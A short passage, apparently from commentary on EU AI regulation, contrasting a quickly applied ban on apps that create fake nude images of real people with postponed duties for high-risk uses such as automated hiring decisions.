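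The same amendment banned apps that create fake nude images of real people, and the ban began to apply on December 2, 2026. The EU wrote the ban and began applying it within about a year because the harm was obvious and the victims could describe it. The postponed duties cover uses such as hiring, where a rejected applicant may never learn that a faulty model made the decision. Companies that dislike those duties now have at least another year to ask for a further delay.
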